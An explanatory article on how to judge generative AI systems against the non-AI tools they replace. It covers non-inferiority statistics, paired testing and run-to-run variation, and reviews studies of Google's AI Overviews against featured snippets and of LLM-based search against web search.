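# Judging generative AI systems against the non-AI tools they replace

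## What it means to compare a generative system with the tool it replaces

Generative AI systems compose text, code or other output in response to a request. Companies now use them for jobs that older software already did, such as answering search queries, advising sick people where to seek care, finding bugs in programs and setting kitchen timers by voice. Each time a generative system replaces an older tool, someone has to decide whether the change is an improvement.

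Deciding whether a generative system should replace an existing tool is narrower than judging how capable the system is. A chatbot could pass a medical exam and still send more people to the wrong clinic than the questionnaire it replaced. To compare the two, a tester has to give both the same job, count what each gets right and wrong, and work out how much the difference matters to the people who rely on the answers. Drug regulators have used comparisons of this kind for decades, and most of the statistics below come from medicine. Makers of consumer software have mostly been free to skip them. This raises the policy question of whether a company should have to prove, before it makes the switch, that the AI is at least as reliable as the tool it replaces.

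### The terms

The *incumbent* is the tool or process that the new system would replace, such as a piece of software, a telephone line staffed by nurses, or a paper form. A *generative system* is an AI system that composes its output (text, code, a forecast) instead of retrieving it or computing it by fixed rules. Many incumbents are *deterministic tools*, meaning software that always gives the same output for the same input, as a pocket calculator does.

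The label "non-AI" is loose, since some of the older tools use AI too. Featured snippets, the boxes that Google fills with passages from web pages, have relied since 2019 on a machine-learning model called BERT, as Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* describes. The important difference is that such tools extract or compute their output instead of composing it. An extracting tool can pick the wrong passage, or one that is itself mistaken, but the reader can open the page it came from. A composed answer may contain a statement that appears in no source.

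*Reliability* is how often a system gives a correct, usable result across the cases it will meet, and how consistently it does so when someone asks again. *User preference* is what people say they like or choose to use, which companies measure through ratings, satisfaction surveys and usage figures. People can prefer a less reliable system because its answers are more pleasant to read. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which a tool gives any answer at all. A search feature that shows a direct answer for seven queries in ten has 70% coverage, while a chatbot that replies to everything has 100% coverage, even if many of its replies are wrong.

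### Why the usual evidence falls short

Developers publish benchmark scores with most new models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers, and each score describes one system. The table of scores usually leaves out the tool the model would replace, often because that tool cannot take the test. A symptom checker that works through a menu of complaints, for example, cannot answer written pharmacology questions. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommend that researchers check whether a traditional method that needs less computing can serve as the baseline, and discuss whether any gain over it justifies the extra computing. The need for this advice suggests that such comparisons were not routine.

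Benchmark scoring also works against tools with limited coverage. Accuracy usually means the share of all questions answered correctly, so a blank scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed popular benchmarks and found that most grade this way. Under this scoring, a system that always guesses will outscore one that gives no answer when it has no good one, and a search feature that shows nothing for three queries in ten looks worse than it is.

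Benchmark scores are also less reliable than they appear. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored one model's output on a set of school mathematics problems twice, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer, and measured accuracy went from 23.2% to 56.6%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that for 11 of them the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the reported size by the usual statistical standard.

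Ratings have a different weakness, which is that the person giving them often asked because they didn't know the answer, and so can't tell whether the one they got was right. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey of what language models cannot do, human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training on their ratings passes that preference on to the model. Usage figures are even weaker evidence when the company has made the new system the default. Ratings are good evidence of what the user is best placed to judge, such as whether a reply was quick or easy to follow.

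The easiest evidence for developers to get is a comparison with the previous model, but a series of these comparisons can mislead even when each one is sound. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, describe this problem in medicine, where it is called "biocreep". Drug A beats a placebo, drug B proves to be not much worse than A, and drug C not much worse than B. Nobody has compared C with A, and if each step allowed a generous loss, C may be worse than the placebo. Similarly, if each software release is allowed to add one percentage point of errors, five releases can raise the error rate from 5% to 10% while passing every check. With a series of AI models, even steady improvement doesn't show that any of them overtook the incumbent tool, unless someone tested the first model against it.

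### An invented example: more answers and more errors

Suppose, as an invented example, that people ask a search feature 10,000 questions and it shows a direct answer to only some of them. A tester asks a generative system the same questions, and it replies to all of them.

| | Incumbent | Generative system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 7,000 | 10,000 | +3,000 |
| Right | 6,650 | 9,200 | +2,550 |
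| Wrong | 350 | 800 | +450 |
| No answer | 3,000 | 0 | −3,000 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 5% | 8% | +3 points |

The new system gives 38% more right answers than the tool it replaces but also more than twice as many wrong ones, so a company and a critic could each cite a true figure to support opposite conclusions. Whether to replace the tool depends on how bad a wrong answer is.

If a right answer does one unit of good, a wrong answer does L units of harm, and no answer counts as zero, then the incumbent is worth 6,650 − 350L and the generative system 9,200 − 800L. The generative system is therefore the better choice only if L is less than about 5.7, meaning that a wrong answer does less than about 5.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer about a film's running time surely does less harm than that, but a wrong answer about whether two medicines are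 safe together could easily do more.

Kalai and colleagues use the same arithmetic to grade models. If an error loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). For L = 5.7, that threshold is 85%, which is also the net share of right answers among the 3,000 extra ones (2,550 out of 3,000). They stress that the harm from an error depends on the setting, since a made-up acronym does much less harm than a wrong load limit for an elevator.

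The calculation favours the generative system because it counts getting no direct answer as worth nothing, although a person in that position still has the list of links below. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that those 3,000 people go on to find 1,500 right answers by themselves and pick up 100 wrong ones. The generative system's lead shrinks to 1,050 right answers, against 350 more wrong ones, and the break-even falls from 5.7 to 3. A fair comparison therefore has to include what people go on to find after the older tool has given its output.

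Real figures can be more lopsided than the invented ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini left 1% of the questions unanswered, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini left 52% unanswered, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model scores two points higher on accuracy, but it also gives 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions. By the break-even sum, it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

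### Superiority and non-inferiority tests

Testing two systems on a sample of cases leaves some doubt about the true difference between them. Statisticians express this doubt as a confidence interval, a range of differences that the data do not rule out. A *superiority test* checks whether the new system is better than the existing one, and it succeeds only if the whole interval lies on the side of improvement. A *non-inferiority test* checks whether the new system is worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance.

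The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, sets out the usual form of a non-inferiority test. The tester assumes that the new treatment is worse than the old one by the margin or more, and rejects that assumption only if the upper end of a 95% interval for how much worse the treatment is falls below the margin. Because only the upper end counts, the risk of a false pass is 2.5%.

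Suppose the non-inferiority margin is one percentage point of extra errors, and the interval for the generative system runs from 0.3 to 0.9 points more errors than the incumbent. The system passes as non-inferior, but it is also demonstrably worse, since the interval excludes zero. Schumi and Wittes point out this oddity, which shows that a non-inferiority result means only that any loss is small enough to tolerate. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), on the statistics of comparing predictive models, gives the usual reason for accepting a loss, which is that the candidate may be cheaper or simpler to run in ways the score does not capture. A generative system's wider coverage could be an advantage of that kind.

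Failing to find a difference between two systems is weak evidence that they perform equally well. If each system answers 200 questions, and the incumbent gets 10 wrong and the generative system 16, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates runs from about −2 to +8 percentage points. The tester can report "no significant difference" even though the generative system could plausibly make eight more errors per hundred questions. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original, and none came with a margin, set in advance, for the largest difference that would still count as equal.

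How many cases does a proper test need? Julious and Campbell, in *Tutorial in Biostatistics*, cover the derivation for outcomes that are either right or wrong. For each arm, meaning each system's separate set of cases, the number is

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (M − d)²**

Here p is the incumbent's error rate, q is the generative system's, M is the margin, and d is how much worse the tester expects the generative system to be. The 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a system that should pass. If both systems have a 5% error rate, d is zero and the bracket comes to 0.095. A margin of one percentage point then makes the divisor 0.0001, and n is about 7,450 cases per arm.

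Doubling the margin from one point to two cuts the required sample to a quarter, about 1,860 cases per arm. If the margin stays at one point but the generative system is really half a point worse, so that d is half the margin, the number rises to about 31,000. A superiority test needs a similarly large sample. *Superiority and non-inferiority* explains that the two calculations mirror each other, and showing that a system has cut errors from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700 cases per arm.

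Compared with the margins used in medical trials, a one-point margin on a 5% error rate is strict in absolute terms but ordinary in relative terms. A drug trial described in *Impact of vaginal microbiota on the clinical efficacy and long-term recurrence* allowed a ten-point margin and needed 127 patients per group. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* reports a median margin of eight points among trials that used a difference in proportions, a margin that would let a 5% error rate rise to 13%. The same review reports a median margin of 20% of the control group's rate, and one point is also 20% of 5%.

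No formula gives the right margin. EMA, the European Union's drug regulator, requires companies to justify their choice case by case, on both clinical and statistical grounds. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of AI models that make automated decisions, uses a margin of two points for accuracy and advises a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a human review.

The tester must also choose what to count. In the invented example, the generative system is superior by a wide margin on right answers per question asked (92% against 66.5%), but it clearly fails a one-point non-inferiority test on errors per answer given (8% against 5%). Both results come from the same 10,000 questions, so a tester who picks the measure after seeing the data can get either one.

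Two further weaknesses of non-inferiority tests carry over from medicine. First, the result means something only if the incumbent performed as it normally does. The FDA warns that if the older drug had no effect during the trial, matching it proves nothing. Matching a search feature is equally uninformative if the test uses questions the feature was never built to answer. Second, careless testing favors the new product. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial so badly mixed up that half the patients in each group take the old drug and half take the new one. The two groups' results will look alike, so the new drug will pass.

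### Testing both systems on the same cases

The figure of 7,450 assumes that each system gets its own set of cases. With software, a tester can use a better design and give both systems the same cases. Only the cases that one system gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. When the two systems mostly agree, the measured difference between them varies less by chance, so the test needs fewer cases.

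The share of cases on which exactly one system is right replaces the square bracket in the formula. If both systems have a 5% error rate and their errors are unrelated, that share is 9.5%, and the tester still needs 7,450 cases but can now use the same set for both systems. If the systems tend to fail on the same hard questions, and exactly one is right on only 4% of cases, about 3,100 cases are enough.

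Kotawala found that the same-case method needed 2.15 times fewer cases than the separate-sample formula at the median of 40 leaderboard pairs. Singh found a ratio of 4.2 across 1,707 comparisons, nearly all between a compressed model and its original. Both ratios come from comparing language models with each other. A generative system and a rule-based incumbent work differently and probably fail on different questions, so the same-case method is likely to save fewer cases when comparing them.

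Testing both systems on the same cases also shows which cases each one fails, which total scores don't show. Singh examined 145 comparisons in which the two models had identical scores, and in 128 of them the models got different questions right.

Suppose that in the invented example, 600 of the generative system's 800 errors fall among the 7,000 questions the incumbent can answer, where the incumbent makes only 350. The best design then uses both systems. The incumbent answers its 7,000 questions and the generative system answers the remaining 3,000, which gives full coverage with 550 errors (350 from the incumbent and 200 from the generative system). A design in which a generative model and a deterministic tool each do part of the job is called a *hybrid system*. A tester who compares only the totals will miss this option.

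Same-case testing works less well when the test measures how people perform with each tool, because someone who has worked through a medical case with a symptom checker already has an answer in mind when they repeat it with a chatbot. Trials with human participants therefore usually split them into groups. The *control arm* is the group that works without the new system, usually with the incumbent.

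### Variation between runs, and rare severe errors

A deterministic tool needs one run per case, but a generative system needs several because it may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

An 8% error rate can describe two different systems. One fails on the same 8% of questions every time, so its users can learn which kinds of question to avoid. The other has an 8% chance of failing each time it is asked any question. Someone who asks it the same question five times has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one wrong answer, with no indication of which answers are wrong.

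In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how well one run of a task predicts the next. They run each task several times, take the success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They use "reliability" in a narrower sense, for qualities separate from the average success rate.

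Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general assistant work and one for simulated customer service. The results varied between runs even though the researchers turned off randomness in the output where the models allowed it. Consistency was low across all the models, and overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months, while accuracy rose a good deal. Many models also did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, but a single run per case is not enough to judge a system of this kind.

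Averages also count every error alike, and repetition does not fix this. Suppose that both systems get 500 questions out of 10,000 wrong. All of the incumbent's errors are out-of-date opening hours. The generative system makes 490 errors of that kind, but in the other ten it states that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe. The error rates are identical, so a non-inferiority test on them would probably pass the generative system. A test with 7,450 cases would contain seven or eight of the dangerous answers, but a tester would notice them only by sorting the errors by severity. If the true rate of dangerous answers were one in 10,000, a test of that size would contain none about half the time. To be 95% confident that an error is rarer than one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 cases with no such error.

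Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average could look good even for a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a failure in its own right. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposed reporting format for AI agents in finance, takes the same approach. Testers report how often errors occur and how severe they are, keep the measures separate, set minimum results before the first run, and add runs where mistakes would be more serious.

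How high those minimums should be depends partly on who sees the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be a useful assistant if a person checks each result, but it may be unacceptable if no one does.

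## Google's AI Overviews and the featured snippets before them

Before 2024, Google Search often put a featured snippet, a passage from a single web page, at the top of its results. In May 2024 Google began showing people in the United States *AI Overviews*, short texts that a language model composes from several pages. Overviews usually appear above every other result. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical Overviews, reports that Google Search has 2.5 billion monthly users.

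Featured snippets, the non-AI tool in this comparison, are disappearing. In *Goodbye, Featured Snippets* (2025), Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, analysed a million results pages from the first half of 2025 and found that snippets declined as Overviews spread. It concluded that Overviews had very likely replaced them. If this continues, fewer snippets will remain to test Overviews against.

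### How each feature answers, and how it fails

To produce a snippet, Google's systems pick a page that seems to answer the query, copy a passage from it and often highlight the key phrase. A snippet normally relies on one page, so a bad choice of page usually means a bad answer.

In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google explains that a customized version of its Gemini model works with the company's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. The ranking systems find relevant pages. Then, in a step that featured snippets don't have, the model writes a summary of those pages, with links to pages that should support it. This lets an Overview answer a question that no single passage covers.

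Google says AI Overviews seldom invent things because they are designed to show only what top web results support. It attributes most errors to misread queries, misread web pages and a shortage of good pages on the subject. The best-known example of a shortage is the query "How many rocks should I eat?". Almost nobody had written seriously about it, and the Overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. A snippet could have failed in the same way by quoting the article.

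A composed answer can also be wrong when its source is right. When someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but its answer was that there was no record of his induction. A featured snippet quotes the page, so it might have shown the wrong part of the list but could not have included that false statement.

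Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries between March and April 2026, split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims, and compared each claim with the pages the Overview cited. Of these claims, 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages and another 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. Some of the 7.0% may be supported, since the researchers could not read past paywalls and left out social media pages. Claims cited to more credible sites were about as likely to go unsupported as the rest, so choosing better sources would probably not fix the problem.

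### Google's claim of parity

Within weeks of the US launch, people were sharing screenshots of absurd Overviews, including one that suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. In a blog post at the end of May 2024, Google wrote that many of the screenshots were fake but some of the errors were real, and that it had made more than a dozen technical changes in response. It also stated that in its tests, Overviews had an accuracy rate "on par" with that of featured snippets.

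This comparison uses the right incumbent and the right measure for judging a replacement. Google said that before launch it had evaluated Overviews on samples of typical queries, tried them on a share of live search traffic, and red-teamed them, meaning that testers tried to provoke bad output. It also gave one figure, that fewer than one in seven million queries with an Overview had produced a violation of its content policies. That figure counts harmful or obscene text, not factual errors such as a wrong date.

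Google did not give the accuracy rate of either feature, the number of queries, who or what judged the answers, or the standard they applied. The technology news site 9to5Google wrote at the time that the company had shared no data to support the claim. Google's March 2025 explainer mentions its long-running programme of human quality raters and "side-by-side analyses", but also contains no accuracy figures.

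Without those details, "on par" could mean several things. It is a non-inferiority claim with no stated margin, so the reader cannot tell whether Google would have counted a gap of half a point or of five points as parity. The meaning also depends on whether Google tested both features on the same queries. Google built Overviews for more complex questions than snippets usually handle, and equal accuracy on harder questions would be a real achievement. If Google tested each feature only on the queries it appeared for, the two rates are hard to compare.

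Two features with the same accuracy per answer can also make different numbers of errors if one answers more questions. In one set of 1,508 health questions that outside researchers put to Google in 2025, 1,272 produced an Overview and 490 a snippet. If both features were wrong 5% of the time (an invented rate), the Overviews would have given about 64 wrong answers and the snippets about 25. The Overviews would also have given more right answers, about 1,208 against 465, so the choice between them would again depend on how much harm a wrong answer does.

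Google's public case for Overviews has relied more on preference. The company reports that people who use them search more and are more satisfied with their results, but it gives no figures for either claim. It also reports that more than a billion people had used Overviews by March 2025, but Google puts them on the results page without users asking for them. People outside the company can't tell how much the accuracy tests influenced the decision to launch.

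### An audit of answers about pregnancy and baby care

The 1,508 questions come from *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the most direct outside comparison of the two features. The researchers chose pregnancy and baby care because people make frequent decisions about both and often rely on search. They took 1,037 real questions from a public collection of queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine and balanced them by type ("when", "how to", yes/no and so on). They added 471 by writing 157 yes/no questions in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. Software submitted all of the questions to Google from a New York address on 8 and 9 April 2025, without logging in.

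Both features appeared for 322 questions. Annotators marked a pair of answers inconsistent if the two clearly conflicted, but not if one only gave extra detail. They found 32.3% of the pairs inconsistent, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 33%). The share rose to 40.7% when they compared only the highlighted phrases, which may be all that a hurried reader sees.

Only 1.8% of pairs, about six, gave opposite answers, such as safe and unsafe. In 18.7% the numbers did not match, for instance when time ranges did not overlap. Another 11.8% differed in other ways, such as how serious a risk was or whether to ask a doctor first. Questions that began with "when" were the worst, with mismatched numbers in 57% of pairs. Some of those mismatches probably reflect real disagreement among medical sources, since babies develop at different rates.

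The audit cannot show which feature was right, because Hu and colleagues compared the answers with each other and did not check them against medical guidance. When one answer is "safe" and the other is "unsafe", at least one must be wrong. The errors in the 104 or so inconsistent pairs could come from the Overviews, the snippets, or any mixture of the two. Agreement does not prove that two answers are right either, because both may draw on the same mistaken page.

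To find out which feature was right more often, a panel of midwives and doctors would have had to grade only the 104 or so pairs that conflicted, since the pairs that agreed could not affect the answer.

Hu and colleagues also scored the features separately on several other qualities:

| | Featured snippets | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared for | 32.5% of questions | 84% of questions |
| Highly relevant to the question | 88.7% | 96.6% |
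| Advised seeing a health professional | 7% | 11% |
| Links to low-credibility sites, among the most-linked sites | 9% | 17% |

Overviews did better on relevance and coverage. They also more often carried a *safeguard*, which in this study means advice to consult a health professional, although both rates are low. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need one, and many probably don't. The two rates also come from different sets of questions, because Overviews appeared far more often. Snippets linked less to social media and online shops that the researchers rated as low in credibility, but they used business and shopping sites overall more than ordinary search results did.

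The audit also found 157 Overviews in the code of the results pages that Google had generated but hidden from users. When a hidden Overview shared a page with a snippet, the two were consistent 31% of the time, compared with 67% for visible Overviews. About 16% of the hidden Overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. So Google was filtering out some of its worst answers, and the visible Overviews were better than the model's raw output.

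These results describe one subject, in English, over two days in April 2025. Google has upgraded the model behind Overviews since then.

### The Oumi analysis

Oumi, an AI start-up, made the first large outside measurement of whether Overviews are correct, at the request of the New York Times. It ran two rounds of 4,326 searches using the short factual questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA. Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The Times reported these results in an article that The Star republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026).

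The links in AI Overviews got worse over the same period. The Times reported that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October, before the upgrade, and 56% in February, after it.

Webb (2026) explains the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, on the company's blog. Software ran each search, took a screenshot of the Overview, converted it to text and collected the passages it cited. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, compared the answer with the known one, and HallOumi++, an Oumi model, checked every claim against the cited passages. Oumi assessed only 1,609 of the Gemini 3 Overviews, leaving out queries that produced no Overview and those whose cited passages the software could not find. Of these, 91% contained the right answer, and 39% were both right and fully supported.

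The rise from 37% to 56% is based on a smaller set of 158 queries, those that gave usable Overviews in both rounds. Webb's chart gives the two figures as shares of all 158 Overviews, but the Times article gives them as shares of the correct ones. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. A rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few queries the real increase could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 points.

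"Not fully supported" is a strict test, since one unsupported detail fails an otherwise sound Overview. Oumi also checked claims only against the cited passages, although the model may have used other text on the same pages. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims. Xu and colleagues found support for 89%, but they compared claims with whole pages and used trending searches instead of trivia. Both differences probably contribute to the gap.

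Google spokesman Ned Adriance rejected the analysis, saying that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. In a fuller version of the statement, quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), the company also objected to using one AI model to grade another.

The strongest complaint is that the questions are unrepresentative. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong in screening, and that it designed the test for models without internet access. Overviews could well be right more than 91% of the time on everyday searches. The benchmark's own wrong answers probably matter less. Google prefers its own smaller, corrected version of SimpleQA, but Webb notes that Gemini models' scores on the two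 versions differ by no more than about three points.

Oumi's defence of its use of AI judges is weaker. Its staff checked the judges' decisions by hand, but the only sample Webb describes consisted of 25 Overviews, which is enough to catch a judge that fails often but too few to measure a small error rate. According to the Times article, the same query can also produce a right answer and then a wrong one seconds later, so repeating all 4,326 searches would produce a somewhat different set of errors.

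The main limit of Oumi's analysis as evidence about replacement is that it tested Overviews in October and again in February, but didn't test snippets or ordinary results pages on the same questions. The improvement from 85% to 91% therefore doesn't show whether Overviews are more accurate than snippets, which could have been right 80% or 98% of the time on these questions. The Decoder also asks whether people end up with more correct information than they would without Overviews.

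Two of the errors in the Times article suggest that the older search results would have done better in some cases but not necessarily in others. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the Overview said there were no credible reports of his death. Directly beneath it was a Daily Mail headline about the death, so the old list of links would have served him better. Another Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year was 1986. One of its sources, a Wikipedia page, contained both years, so a snippet from that page could have shown either.

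Oumi could have compared AI Overviews with Google's non-AI results, though it would have been awkward. It could have recorded the featured snippet wherever Google still showed one, and asked people to answer the remaining questions from the results page with the Overview removed, since without a snippet people have to read the links themselves. This second part would be expensive because it needs human participants.

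### Hiding Overviews from people who normally see them

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a draft from April 2026, reports an experiment that included a group who searched without Overviews. Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser and had them install an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. Of the 1,065 participants, 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted every Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 were sent to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, for every query. The relevant comparison is between the first two groups. Agarwal and Sen call the people who saw Overviews the control group because Google now normally shows them, so the treatment group is the one whose search was closest to the non-AI version.

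The results page without Overviews only approximates the incumbent, because the extension removed Overviews but did not bring back any snippet that Google might have shown in their place. The experiment therefore compares today's results page with the same page minus its Overview, not with the page of early 2024.

Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June 2026 as *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported the new figures in detail. The two main groups made 68,089 searches, and Google generated an Overview for about 41% of them. On those searches, people who saw the Overview made an average of 0.37 organic clicks (clicks on unpaid results that lead to outside websites), compared with 0.62 for people whose Overview the extension had deleted. That is a 39.8% drop, up from 38% in the April draft. The share of searches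 that ended without an organic click was 73% with the Overview and 54% without it. Where Google had generated no Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

The 41% figure also helps refine a much-repeated estimate from the Oumi analysis that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would mean 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search produced an Overview. If 41% do, the total is about 21 million, which still assumes that people ask questions as hard as SimpleQA's. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on only 13.7% of trending queries, so the total depends heavily on what people search for.

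Fewer clicks hurt the websites that lose them, but they do not show that searchers are worse off. Someone who finds the answer on the results page doesn't need to click, and featured snippets reduced clicks in the same way. But searchers who click less are also less likely to catch errors. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside Overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks, so people seldom opened the pages that could have shown a claim was unsupported.

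Google has argued that the clicks people make after seeing an Overview are higher quality because people stay longer on the page. The revised paper tests this with three measures: how often people went straight back to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None differed meaningfully between the groups.

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of its information and how easy it was to find things, each on a five-point scale. Overall satisfaction averaged about 4 in both groups, and the revised paper describes the differences on all three questions as precisely estimated zeros. More than 95% of participants in each group had noticed no change to their search results or were unsure. This is much better evidence about preference than Google's own statements, because participants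 were randomly assigned to see Overviews or not. However, the survey questions were broad and covered two weeks of searching in which most queries produced no Overview, so they could miss a benefit for particular kinds of query.

The experiment is less informative about Google's claim that Overviews lead people to search more. In the April draft, people with Overviews averaged 98 searches, and people without them made about 5 fewer. The 95% interval runs from roughly 22 fewer to 12 more, so the result is compatible with both Google's claim and its opposite.

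The AI Mode group was clearly less happy, rating satisfaction 1.14 points lower and the quality of information 1.15 points lower. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because many of these participants uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, so the true gap may be wider. Participants whose Overviews were deleted stayed in the study at about the same rate as those who saw Google as usual.

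Agarwal and Sen did not measure accuracy. Their entry in a public registry of trials, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists clicks, time on the page and activity on the websites people visited next. The extension could record that a participant searched for a drug's side effects and left without clicking, but not whether that person had learned the right answer. Participants chose their own searches, so there was no answer key. Checking what people learn requires questions with known answers, as in experiments that assign search tasks.

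## Experiments that set chat-based search against web search

In the spring of 2023, when chat-based search was new, Spatharioti, Rothschild and two colleagues at Microsoft randomly assigned people to use either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that powers chatbots (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). The participants all worked on tasks with known answers, unlike those in Agarwal and Sen's study.

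### Choosing between two cars

The 90 participants, all in the United States, imagined they ran a delivery business in a city. In each of five tasks, they saw two SUVs and had to pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Each task had one right answer, and finding it took four measurements and a little division.

One group used a search engine that ran on Microsoft's Bing and returned links with short descriptions. The other group used a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This tool answered questions in sentences, using what the model had learned in training rather than a web search, and did not cite sources or remember earlier questions. The researchers set it to give identical replies to identical queries, so the experiment did not measure variation between runs. Neither group knew what technology it was using.

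The first four tasks compared popular cars for which GPT-3.5 usually gave correct information. The fifth task was the same for all participants and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers chose this car because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task called for the figure with the seats down.

| | Web search | LLM tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
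| Average queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The LLM group took half as long as the web search group and liked its tool much more. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four tasks, with a three-point difference that is well within chance. The LLM group did far worse on the fifth task, but in a survey right afterward, its members rated the reliability of their results just as highly as the web searchers did.

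How people used the LLM tool on the fifth task explains the result. Of the 51 people who had it, 30 asked one question and stopped. All 23 who got a wrong reply chose the wrong car, and all seven who got a correct reply chose the right one. Most of the 23 had pasted in the task's question verbatim, while most of the seven had put it in their own words. Another ten people asked two questions, and their choices also matched the replies. The remaining 11 asked four or more, got correct figures and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong reply checked it with another query, so the group's decisions were exactly as accurate as the tool.

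The researchers picked a question that the model got wrong, so the 47% figure doesn't estimate how often such a tool misleads people. Whether the tool is more accurate than web search overall depends on how common such questions are. If its three-point lead on the easier tasks is real, the lead disappears once about one question in 16 is like the fifth one. If the lead is due to chance, any such questions make the LLM group less accurate.

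The web searchers did better than the researchers expected. Many found pages that already compared the two cars, so they needed fewer than four searches. Their 93% on the last task comes from a small group, with a 95% interval of 76% to 98%, but even the lower end is well above the LLM group's result.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which people used both Bing Chat, which searches the web, and Bing's ordinary search across 24 tasks. They were more satisfied with Bing Chat on every task and felt more successful with it, but they performed no better.

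### Highlighting doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would make people check the tool's answers. All 120 participants used an LLM tool, which this time ran on the older GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface showed the probability that model assigned to each piece of text it produced. One group saw plain replies. A second group saw measurements marked in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red marks, plus green marks on the more probable measurements.

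On the hard task, 26% of people who saw replies without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours. The highlights helped by prompting people to ask more queries. People without highlights averaged 2.2 queries on that task, while the highlighted groups averaged 3.0 and 3.6.

People did not like the more accurate versions any better. On average, they rated their experience 4.2 out of 5 with the plain tool, 3.9 with the red-only version and 3.7 with the two-colour version. With about 40 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, but a company that chose by rating would have picked the plain tool, which led to the most wrong decisions.

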